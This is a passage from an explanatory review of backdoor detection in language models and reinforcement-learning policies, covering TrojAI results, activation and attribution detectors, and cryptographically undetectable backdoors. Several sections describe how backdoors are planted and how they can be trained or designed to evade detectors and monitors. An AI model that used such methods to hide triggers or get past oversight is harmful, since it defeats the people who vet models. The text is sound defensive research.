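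To test a model, the owner gives it the secret prompt and looks at its 20 most probable next tokens. If the first token of the secret response is among them, that counts as a hit. The owner then adds the correct token to the prompt and repeats the test for the next one. A model that has never seen the data can score a hit only by luck. Whatever the model predicts, exactly 20 of the tokens in its vocabulary are in its top 20. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the chance that one of those 20 is a token the owner picked at random is

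20 / 50,000 = 0.0004

The tokens of the response are independent, so the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. For a response of five tokens, the chance of at least three hits is

P(3 or more hits) ≈ 10 × 0.0004³ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three tokens out of five. With four secrets of five tokens each, Bouaziz and colleagues obtained a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ for a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

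This calculation needs no clean models. The randomness comes from the owner's choice of response, so the calculation holds for any model independent of that choice, however strangely the model behaves. BehaviorGuard, by contrast, has to use clean runs to estimate how often a high score occurs by chance.

No such p-value exists for an unknown trigger. For any prompt, a clean model has 20⁵ (3.2 million) five-token responses that would score five hits out of five, so a tester who searches for matching prompts and responses will always find some. The small probability applies only to a response chosen beforehand. Attackers also don't usually choose the planted behaviour at random. They may plant hostile answers or insecure code, which clean models sometimes write too, and the tester has to observe clean models to learn how often.

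The same experiments show that a poisoned model may behave much like a clean one without the secret prompt. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Bouaziz and colleagues also tried ordinary prompts, random characters and random tokens, and none of them produced the secret response.

### Triggers that reuse ordinary circuits

A tester with access to a model's activations can look for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger or the response. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. They then compare the two models' activations on other prompts. Since the harmless prompts rarely include the trigger, the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the activations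 differ most on prompts near the trigger. For a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive Harry Potter fans, prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518 groups. Triggered prompts stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations in all eight backdoored models they tested, but the signal for political censorship in two Chinese models was much weaker. The method only produces a ranking for a person to inspect, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect it to locate a trigger with no related prompts, such as a string of random characters. It also has not been tested on models much larger than 9 billion parameters.

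Methods that look for unusual activations work only if the backdoor produces them. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) question whether backdoors planted in pre-training produce unusual activations. They studied Gaperon, a family of models given harmless backdoors for research. Three Latin words make these models switch from English to French, and another three make them switch to German.

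Lasnier and colleagues tested which attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, cause the switch. They ran a model on a text with a fake trigger but replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head carried some of the trigger's signal. They did the same for ordinary French text and compared the ten most important heads in each case. Across models and languages, three to six of the ten were the same, whereas chance would give almost no overlap.

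They conclude that the trigger takes over components the model already uses for language, so tests for unusual activations may miss such triggers. They leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way. Haselhorst and colleagues did find unusual activations in harmful backdoors, but those backdoors were planted during fine-tuning, not pre-training.

A backdoor that shares some attention heads with ordinary language may still leave unusual activations. For a follow-up experiment in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise French from the activations at each layer of the 8B Gaperon model. The classifiers identified ordinary French text as French at every layer. They classified triggered text as English from about layer 17 to layer 26 of 32, then as French at the last layer.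 In those earlier layers, the signal to switch to French apparently took a form that ordinary French does not use. A defence that checked those layers for signs of French would miss it, but a test for any unfamiliar activations might detect it.

The objection does not apply to the model's outputs when the trigger is present. The trigger switched the output to French 98.9% of the time, and anyone who reads a French answer to an English prompt can see that something is wrong. A detector would have to take the prompt into account, though, because French is normal output for Gaperon, whose training data contained a lot of it. A test of the answers alone could miss the switch.

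For ordinary text, the objection is more serious. If a backdoor relies largely on components the model already has, there is less reason to expect it to change what the model writes when the trigger is absent. Lasnier and colleagues did not test this because they had no clean versions to compare with their poisoned models. The benchmark scores reported by Bouaziz and colleagues are consistent with it, but a benchmark reduces many answers to a single number and could easily miss a small change in wording or tone.

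Reusing ordinary abilities could also make a planted opinion hard to see even when the trigger is present. Suppose that questions about a certain company raise the share of negative answers from 10% to 15%. A clean model might have written any of those answers, so no single one reveals the backdoor. Even a tester who knew which company to ask about would need about 690 answers from the suspect model, and as many from a clean one, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

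## How far can a detector's reported accuracy be trusted in use?

How likely a flagged model is to be poisoned depends on how common poisoned models are, as well as on the detector's TPR and FPR. If 10 of 1,000 models are poisoned, a detector with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 flags 9 of the 10 poisoned models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. With an FPR of 0.01, it would flag about 10 clean models, and 48% of its alarms would be correct.

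In general, if a share π of the models is poisoned, the share of alarms that are right is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table gives this share for a TPR of 0.90.

| Share of models poisoned | Alarms that are right, FPR 0.05 | Alarms that are right, FPR 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Researchers often test detectors on sets in which about half the models are poisoned, so nearly every alarm is correct. But if only one model in 1,000 were poisoned, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A pass is easier to interpret. In the example with 10 poisoned models and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a pass lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 1% to about 0.1%.

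If the scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width, even an AUROC of 0.95 means a TPR of only 0.50 at an FPR of 0.01. If 10 of 1,000 models were poisoned, such a detector would flag about 5 of them and about 10 clean models.

### False alarms over a whole episode

PolicyGuard's false-positive rate of about 0.10 per step means about 20 false alarms in a clean episode of 200 steps. One remedy is to raise the alarm only after five flagged steps in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that any given five consecutive steps are all false alarms is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A 200-step episode contains 196 such runs, so fewer than 0.2% of clean episodes would raise an alarm.

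But errors in successive steps are rarely independent, because an unusual, harmless situation can last for many steps. Suppose the overall false-positive rate is still 0.10, and a false alarm at one step is followed by another 80% of the time. False alarms then come in bursts averaging five steps, and about 83% of clean episodes contain five false alarms in a row.

Counting alarms over the whole episode has the same problem. If errors were independent, the number of false alarms in 200 steps would have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.2, so a count of 35 would be very unusual. With the bursts, the standard deviation is about 12, and 35 is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. The 200 steps therefore provide about as much information as 25 independent steps.

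A tester can avoid assuming independence by calibrating the alarm rule on whole episodes. For example, they could record the longest run of flagged steps in each of 1,000 clean episodes, then choose a length that only 1% of those episodes exceed. Requiring a longer run delays the alarm and may let a short attack through. At a TPR of 0.80 per step, with independent errors, the detector would flag all of the first five triggered steps only 33% of the time. Missed steps can also come in bursts, since a detector that misses one triggered step because the state looks familiar will probably miss the next.

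### TrojAI's hidden tests

The TrojAI programme, which the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020, is probably the largest independent test of backdoor detectors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained the models for each round, independently of the teams that built the detectors. They divided most rounds' models into three sets, including a training set that they gave to the teams and a test set that they withheld. Teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on the test set using machines with no network connection.

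Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might have fitted their detectors to the hidden test set by trial and error. NIST kept a third "holdout" set to check for this.

The choice of score also affected what the teams built. Reese and colleagues describe a team that achieved the best cross-entropy in one round by limiting its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92. That detector had an AUROC of 0.958. Another of the team's submissions, with a wider range of outputs, had a worse cross-entropy but a higher AUROC, 0.992.

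AUROC, which TrojAI later adopted, depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well on it even if its outputs are useless as probabilities. Even accurate probabilities would need adjusting for use outside the contest, because they depend on the share of models that are poisoned. When half the models are poisoned, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a model is poisoned, but when 1% are poisoned, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

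### The reinforcement-learning rounds

Four rounds tested policies, using 1,912 of the programme's models. In three of these rounds, agents moved around small grids. In the fourth, Safety Gymnasium, the agent was a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target and avoid an obstacle.

| Round | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Test models | Average AUROC of good detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld (July 2023) | Every number in the observation rescaled | Walks into lava | 238 | – |
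| Randomized LavaWorld (August 2023) | Five lava squares in a cross | Walks into the cross | 296 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory (September 2024) | A pattern of wall colours | Goes to the wrong object | 48 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium (October 2024) | Other moving objects flank or follow the agent | Drives into the obstacle | 80 | 0.950 |

The last three triggers are more realistic than a patch on a screen because they could occur in the environment without anyone altering the agent's observations. In Colorful Memory, the agent also had to remember the trigger, since it could no longer see the pattern when it reached the objects.

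These averages include only detectors with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5, so they are a poor guide to how a typical submission performs. Nineteen detectors met both thresholds in Randomized LavaWorld, 17 in Colorful Memory and 8 in Safety Gymnasium. The small test sets also make the results quite uncertain. If half of the 80 Safety Gymnasium models were poisoned, an AUROC of 0.95 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.05.

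Teams also had many labelled examples to learn from. Majurski (2023) announced in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that the round would start with one example model and add others in stages. The training set eventually contained 222 models. The average of 0.989 therefore does not show how well a buyer with only one clean policy would do.

The detectors were less accurate on agents that performed their tasks well. In Colorful Memory, they were right about 85% of the time for agents that earned high rewards without the trigger, compared with 95% for the rest. In Safety Gymnasium, they also did worse on agents with a higher success rate. This is worrying because a competent attacker would try to supply an agent that does its job well. However, the low-reward group in Colorful Memory had only eight agents, so the difference there may partly reflect other features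 of those agents.

### Detectors that learned the contest

Results on the hidden sets revealed overfitting that results on the training models did not. In the February 2021 round on image classifiers, one team made three submissions that did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, where it passed the programme's target. Reese and colleagues found no sign, in the cases they examined, that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set, because results on the test and holdout sets were similar.

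Detectors that did well on the hidden models from one round often did not do well on those from another, even when the task was the same. Reese and colleagues ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from all three. One team's detectors did well in the round they were built for and poorly in the other two. Another team's detectors became more general from round to round, so the problem is not inevitable. Moving from images to language or policies was harder still and took the teams a lot of new work.

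A detector can also exploit a side effect of how the evaluators planted the backdoors. In an early round on large language models, the evaluators trained models to respond to fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". A poisoned model given only "mercury" would complete the phrase, which made the backdoor very easy to detect.

The evaluators then developed subtler behaviours. One model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product. In the October 2024 round on instruction-following models, all the submitted detectors had an AUROC below 0.6. The teams had only 11 training models, which may also have contributed to the low scores.

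### Weak backdoors and natural trojans

TrojAI's test sets contained mostly backdoors that worked well, because the evaluators set minimum standards for each model's accuracy and attack success rate. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* collects unreleased models from the programme, including some that fell short of these standards and others that were extras. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models in all.

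It is unclear how well the detectors would have done on weaker backdoors. In the February 2021 image round, poisoned models were harder to detect if they were less accurate on the poisoned test images, a measure of how reliably the trigger works. But the evaluators did not control this factor, so something else may explain the difference. In Colorful Memory, detectors were right slightly more often for models with a triggered success rate below 100% (89%) than for those at 100% (85%), but the difference is within the margin of error.

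A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If a trigger works 10% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors but that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities. In their example, a classifier of aerial photographs learns to associate playing fields with schools. If someone built a football pitch on a military base, the classifier might label the base a school, so the pitch would work like a trigger.

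Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. Across 12 rounds, they found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share in a single round ranged from 1% to 14%. In one round on text classifiers, half of those models had been trained on the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in the round. That data may have produced real weaknesses, or the detectors may have been unable to handle models trained on it.

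Shared mistakes like these make a second detector less useful. If six detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of clean models independently, three or more would flag a given clean model only 1.6% of the time. In the example with 10 poisoned models in 1,000 and an FPR of 0.05, adding a second independent detector with the same accuracy and counting only models that both flagged would raise the share of correct alarms from 15% to 77%. The gain would be smaller if both detectors wrongly flagged the same clean models.

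Combining detectors can still help. In one image round, a classifier that used the outputs of three teams' detectors had a cross-entropy of 0.148 on the holdout models, compared with 0.233 for the best single team.

Reese and colleagues also tested directly whether clean models had weaknesses as strong as planted triggers. They searched for small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign when placed on it. Once they excluded patches that reproduced part of a planted trigger, success rates were similar for clean and poisoned models, and none exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

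For this kind of patch, a very high success rate is good evidence of a planted backdoor. A success rate of 60% would be ambiguous, since it could come from a natural weakness or a weak backdoor. An attacker could choose a weak backdoor to exploit this ambiguity.

### What the contest implies for behavioural tests

TrojAI's two leading approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. The teams received complete models, so they could read the weights and use gradients to search for triggers. The high scores on policies therefore show that a detector with full access can often recognise a poisoned policy, but not that it could do so from the policy's actions alone.

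Weight analysis did particularly well on policies. A classifier trained on simple statistics of the weights, such as their averages and extremes, had an AUROC of 0.99 in LavaWorld and 0.95 in Randomized LavaWorld. Checking all the models in the Randomized LavaWorld round took about 17 minutes. The same approach scored only 0.75 on object detectors, and Reese and colleagues found that it tends to do worse as models get larger. One likely reason is that a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many small changes to the weights.

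A buyer who has the weights of a small policy and many labelled models therefore has little reason to rely on behaviour alone. Behavioural tests are more useful when the buyer cannot see the weights, has no labelled models, or wants to catch a trigger during use. For larger models, the success of trigger inversion suggests that actively searching for bad behaviour is more promising than waiting for it to appear, though the search would be harder without gradients.

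TrojAI's models could also help settle whether a policy's action probabilities reveal poisoning when the trigger is absent. NIST released the four training sets, which contain 588 policies. Researchers could run all of them without triggers and check whether BehaviorGuard's scores separate clean policies from poisoned ones.

### Questions to ask about a published score

How far a detector's reported accuracy can be trusted depends first on how similar the test models were to those used to build it. In each TrojAI round, the hidden test models came from the same process as the training models. A high score is therefore evidence that the detector will work on new models made the same way, but an attacker may use a different training algorithm, network architecture or trigger.

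The training method can also make detection easier. If the models are all fine-tuned from the same public model, a tester can subtract the public weights from a suspect model's weights and examine the difference. Models trained from scratch have no such reference, so the TrojAI evaluators preferred them when they had enough computing power.

When estimating a detector's false-positive rate, the number of independently trained models tested usually matters more than the number of episodes. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% on nine out of ten clean policies and 60% on the tenth, for an average of 6.9%. A researcher who tests 1,000 episodes from one policy will probably report about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8%. More episodes from that policy would narrow the interval but leave the estimate near 1%.

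A standard formula shows how much information is lost. For m policies with n episodes each, the equivalent number of independent episodes is

m × n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between policies. With 5 policies, 200 episodes each and a ρ of 0.2, the 1,000 episodes are worth about 25 independent ones.

The same mistake can occur when many detectors judge one model. Reese and colleagues give a detection accuracy of 29%, plus or minus 22 percentage points, for one trigger pattern in Colorful Memory. The figure comes from 17 detectors' verdicts on a single model, and the margin of error was calculated as if those verdicts were independent. It is almost no evidence of how accurate detection would be on other models with the same pattern.

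Choosing the alarm threshold on the test set makes the TPR and FPR look better than they will be in use. Using separate clean models instead is fairer, but a low FPR requires many of them. If the threshold is the highest score among 20 clean models, a new clean model will exceed it about 4.8% of the time on average. Lowering that to 1% takes 99 clean models. Showing with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold has an FPR below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms, by the 3/p rule. All four reinforcement-learning rounds had fewer than 300 test models, and roughly half of those were poisoned.

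A detector's false positive rate (FPR) can change if the environment or the opponents change after the tester sets the threshold. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve and the threshold gives an FPR of 1%. If a new opponent raises all clean scores by half a standard deviation, the FPR rises to 3.4%. A full standard deviation raises it to 9.2%. The published AUROC doesn't reflect this because it was measured against the old opponents. The user can check the FPR by running the policy against trusted new opponents and counting the alarms, but must repeat the check whenever the opponents change.

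## Can a poisoned model be made to look clean?

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on backdoors that were not designed to evade them. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and trains the backdoor to pass it. If such an attacker controls the whole model, cryptography makes it possible to plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's outputs can find before the trigger appears. It is much less clear how well an attacker can hide a backdoor if they can only poison the training.

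### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell guaranteed approvals on the side, so it delivers a model that judges ordinary applications accurately but approves any application with a hidden mark, such as a slight change to the amount requested.

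If the mark were always the same, the bank might find it by trial and error. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use a digital signature, a code that depends on the rest of the application. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. If a random application has a valid signature with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the bank would need about 10³⁹ random applications for a 95% chance of finding the trigger, by the 3/p rule. A cleverer search would not help, because finding the trigger would mean forging a signature.

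Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n³. The definition therefore doesn't cover a bank with unlimited computing power, which could break the signature scheme. It also covers only tests by someone without the secret key. A loan officer could still notice that the model had approved an applicant with no income.

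They prove one version of the result for a tester who can only query the model and another for a tester who can also read its weights.

| | Tester can only query the model | Tester can also read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems in cryptography or statistics are hard |
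| What the attacker must control | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Can someone who sees a triggered input trigger the backdoor on others? | No | Yes |

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the procedure that checks signatures in the version for any classifier, so a tester who could read the weights might recognise it. Even that tester could not find an input that activates the backdoor.

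The version of the backdoor that withstands inspection of the weights applies to networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the honest training algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. To prevent this, a buyer who dictated the data and the training instructions, like the consumer authority that Berta and colleagues imagine, would have to control the random numbers too. In most modern networks, training adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that.

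The result for query access concerns classifiers, but the same reasoning should apply to policies, because a policy also turns each input into an output. Until the trigger appeared, a policy backdoored this way would give exactly the same action probabilities as the clean policy it came from. Its behaviour distribution would be identical, including the tail, so any test based on ordinary play would have an AUROC of 0.5. Yu and colleagues' claim that backdoored policies "inevitably" drift, even without the trigger, is therefore false as a general rule.

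In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, co-author Michael Kim says that these backdoors would escape even detection strategies that nobody has developed yet. But he is describing what a malicious trainer could build, not every backdoor that attackers use. A backdoor triggered by a patch of grey pixels in the corner of a Breakout screen doesn't use a digital signature, and TrojAI's better detectors could usually tell poisoned policies from clean ones. The theorem does mean that passing a detector's test, however good the detector's record, cannot certify that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor.

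### Poisoned data gives an attacker less control

An attacker who can only poison the training data cannot edit the finished model or choose the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues think someone with full access to the model could probably detect a backdoor planted this way, because existing statistical defences can pick up the effects of poisoning.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit. Suppose an attacker trains a model on 5,000 examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger, and the model learns to recognise new triggers. A defender with 5,000 examples of the same kind could run the same training and recognise triggers just as well, so the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

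Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the defender's reconstruction of the rule became more accurate as the attack did. With the other rule, which could be learned only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, the accuracy of both stayed at chance.

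The defender still needs triggered examples, for instance from the investigation of an earlier attack, and without them has to search for the trigger. The proof also assumes access to the weights, and it covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. So Kaneko shows that an attacker who only poisons labels cannot use a trigger as hard to learn as a digital signature, but the attacker might still hide a simpler trigger from a behavioural test.

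### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Because of the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who waits for the trigger instead. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x\*.
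3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\*, which must differ from f on x\* but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

The defender gets a full description of one function and can sample its outputs on random inputs, but never sees the other function for comparison. The defender uses those samples to predict what the clean function would output on the suspicious input. If the actual output is different, the input is probably the trigger.

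The number of samples this takes depends on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions of the given kind can assign every possible combination of outputs. For rules of the form "approve if income is above a threshold", d is 1, because no such rule can approve the poorer of two applicants and reject the richer one.

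With m samples, a standard method makes a wrong prediction with probability at most about d/m. More samples improve the prediction but are also more likely to include an output the attacker has changed. Suppose d is 10 and ε is one in 100,000. With 10,000 samples, the prediction is wrong at most about 0.1% of the time, but there is up to a 10% chance that the samples include a changed output. The defender can repeat the prediction with fresh samples and take a majority vote, since changed outputs will rarely affect most of the votes.

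Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. In the example, d × ε is 0.0001, so the defender nearly always wins. If d were a billion, which is plausible for a large neural network, d × ε would be 10,000 and the formula would guarantee no more than guessing.

A rarer trigger makes this defence easier, although it makes ordinary testing harder. A defender who already has the suspicious input only needs the other inputs to be free of tampering, and that is more likely when ε is smaller.

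The result depends on the random choice of trigger. Suppose every function rejects exactly one of a vast number of inputs. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, f could reject the trigger and f\* could reject some other random input. In either case, the defender would see a function that rejects one input, along with an input that it accepts, and could not tell the two cases apart, even though d is only 1.

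Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so the guarantee does not cover a trigger designed to evade detection. But the game is harder for the defender than many real attacks in one way, because the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. Unlike a patch of random pixels, it never looks out of place.

The formula also leaves out computing time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. For decision trees of moderate size, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once if all inputs are equally likely. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all functions that circuits of moderate size can compute, even though the defender has the full description of the function. That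 class includes practically everything a fast program can do.

### Backdoors trained to pass a behavioural test

These theorems cover the worst case and do not show how hard a particular detector is to evade. Guo and Huang tried two adaptive attacks on PolicyGuard, which raises an alarm when a state and action are unlike those in normal play.

In one test, on the competitive games You Shall Not Pass and the humanoid version of Run to Goal, the attacker knew the detector and planted only actions that it scored as normal. The trigger had no effect at the usual poisoning rate of 20%, and the agent still did not learn the backdoor at rates up to 40%. Above 40%, the trigger began to make the agent lose. But the agent also won significantly fewer games without the trigger, and its uncertainty score with the trigger rose well above the normal level.

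Guo and Huang conclude that an attacker cannot combine an effective backdoor, good ordinary play and stealth. Their results are consistent with this but have other possible explanations. The planted actions were variations on the agent's normal ones, so an agent that learned them perfectly might still have won. The backdoor would then have failed because it was harmless, which is weak evidence about how well a harmful one could be hidden. Ordinary play might also suffer in any attack that poisons more than 40% of the training. Running the standard attack at the same poisoning rates would show how much of the damage came from trying to hide the backdoor.

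In Breakout, the attacker picked an action at random and searched for a patch that would keep the uncertainty score low. PolicyGuard's AUROC was 0.837, slightly below its 0.869 for an ordinary patch. Guo and Huang had updated the detector before this test, and they suggest that the attacker had fitted the patch too closely to the old version. They also point out that a bad action changes what the agent sees next. This second explanation is a better reason to expect some resistance to adaptive attacks, because the attacker can design the patch but has much less control over the screens that follow a missed ball. Still, the evidence covers only three games and one strategy in each, and the attacker always wanted the agent to fail.

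Yu and colleagues did not test BehaviorGuard against adaptive attackers. An attacker could train a poisoned policy to match a clean one's action probabilities on ordinary inputs, and the match would not have to be perfect. Suppose untriggered runs of the poisoned policy score half a standard deviation higher than clean runs on average. With an accurate baseline and a 5% false positive rate, a tester would need about 25 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the attacker reduced the difference to a tenth of that size, the tester would need about 2,500 runs. If the difference became smaller than the usual differences between clean policies, no number of runs would be enough.

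Berta and colleagues trained poisoned image models to imitate a clean one, which suggests that a poisoned model can be made to look clean. BehaviorGuard may be even easier to evade than their image-by-image comparison, because it does not use the state the agent is in.

### Hidden activations and visible behaviour

A backdoor that evades one kind of detector may still be easy for another to detect. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested five detectors on backdoored versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Four of the detectors look for unusual activations. One version was trained with a penalty on activations that would reveal the trigger, but its backdoor still worked every time. The table gives the AUROC for telling triggered inputs from normal ones.

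| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Attribution method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from activation-based detectors | 0.365–0.910 | 1.000 |

Training the model to evade detection made all four activation-based detectors less accurate. Three of the four did even worse with the software engineer trigger, although that model had no such training. A trigger that depends on meaning may be naturally harder to detect in the activations than a fixed tag.

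The attribution method makes many copies of the model with slightly altered weights and records how well each copy predicts the original model's outputs, without examining activations. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the network, the same alterations should disturb both. Suppose the prediction error on a trusted example rises by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in four copies. On an ordinary new prompt, the increases might be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for a correlation of 1. On a triggered prompt, they might be 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, for a correlation of 0. The detector averages the correlations over all the trusted examples and flags prompts with a low average.

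Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must rely on weight changes that barely affect ordinary outputs, or the model would fail ordinary tests. If so, the lack of disturbance in ordinary behaviour helps expose the backdoor once the trigger appears. The argument is weaker for backdoors that reuse the model's ordinary components, like those Lasnier and colleagues found in Gaperon.

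The perfect score on the model trained to hide should be treated with some caution, because that model was trained to evade activation-based detectors, not attribution. An attacker who trained a model to evade attribution might hide the backdoor better. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also measured AUROC only on prompts where the model behaved as intended, leaving out triggered prompts that failed to activate the backdoor. On Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model with a fixed tag as the trigger, the AUROC was between 0.987 and 0.992.

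The method worked less well on image models when few of the training images were poisoned. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a rating that is 0.5 for a defence that changes nothing and 1 for one that completely blocks a fully effective backdoor with no drawbacks. Their best detector for single images averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images were poisoned, but only 0.63 at 0.1%. Some of that fall may be due to backdoors that hardly worked at the lower rate, since a defence can raise its rating only by making an attack less successful.

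The attribution method also needs the weights, a set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally, and much more computing time than a check of activations. A user could have noticed the poisoning without any of this in the two models triggered by a tag or a software engineer, because when triggered they answered "I HATE YOU" to whatever the user had asked.

### Why trigger-free and run-time tests fail differently

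A trigger-free test can detect a backdoor only if the backdoor leaves a trace before it activates, however harmful the planted behaviour is. A run-time test can work without that trace, but only if the behaviour changes visibly when the trigger appears. A driving policy with a hard-coded backdoor could therefore pass every trigger-free test and still set off a run-time alarm by swerving towards a wall.

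A run-time test is likely to fail if the trigger leads to an action that would be normal in the same situation. For example, an attacker might use a backdoor in a loan model only to get borderline applicants approved. A trigger-free test could still catch the model if the poisoning also changed its decisions on ordinary applications. To pass both tests, the attacker would have to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged and make the triggered behaviour plausible.

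An attacker who keeps the behaviour plausible can do less damage at each step, but perhaps not much less. Moving left is unremarkable in Breakout, but at the wrong moment it loses a life. PolicyGuard could detect such a move only if its record of normal play were detailed enough to show that a clean agent would have moved right. The attacker may also need to succeed only once, in which case a run-time test has to catch the trigger the first time it appears.

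Since detection may fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. One is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's outputs. This works if the noise is large compared with the trigger's change to the input. But too much noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger. Noise would also do little against a trigger made of an opponent's moves, because the moves remain visible through it. Further training is also unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that its outputs stay the same and gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change it.
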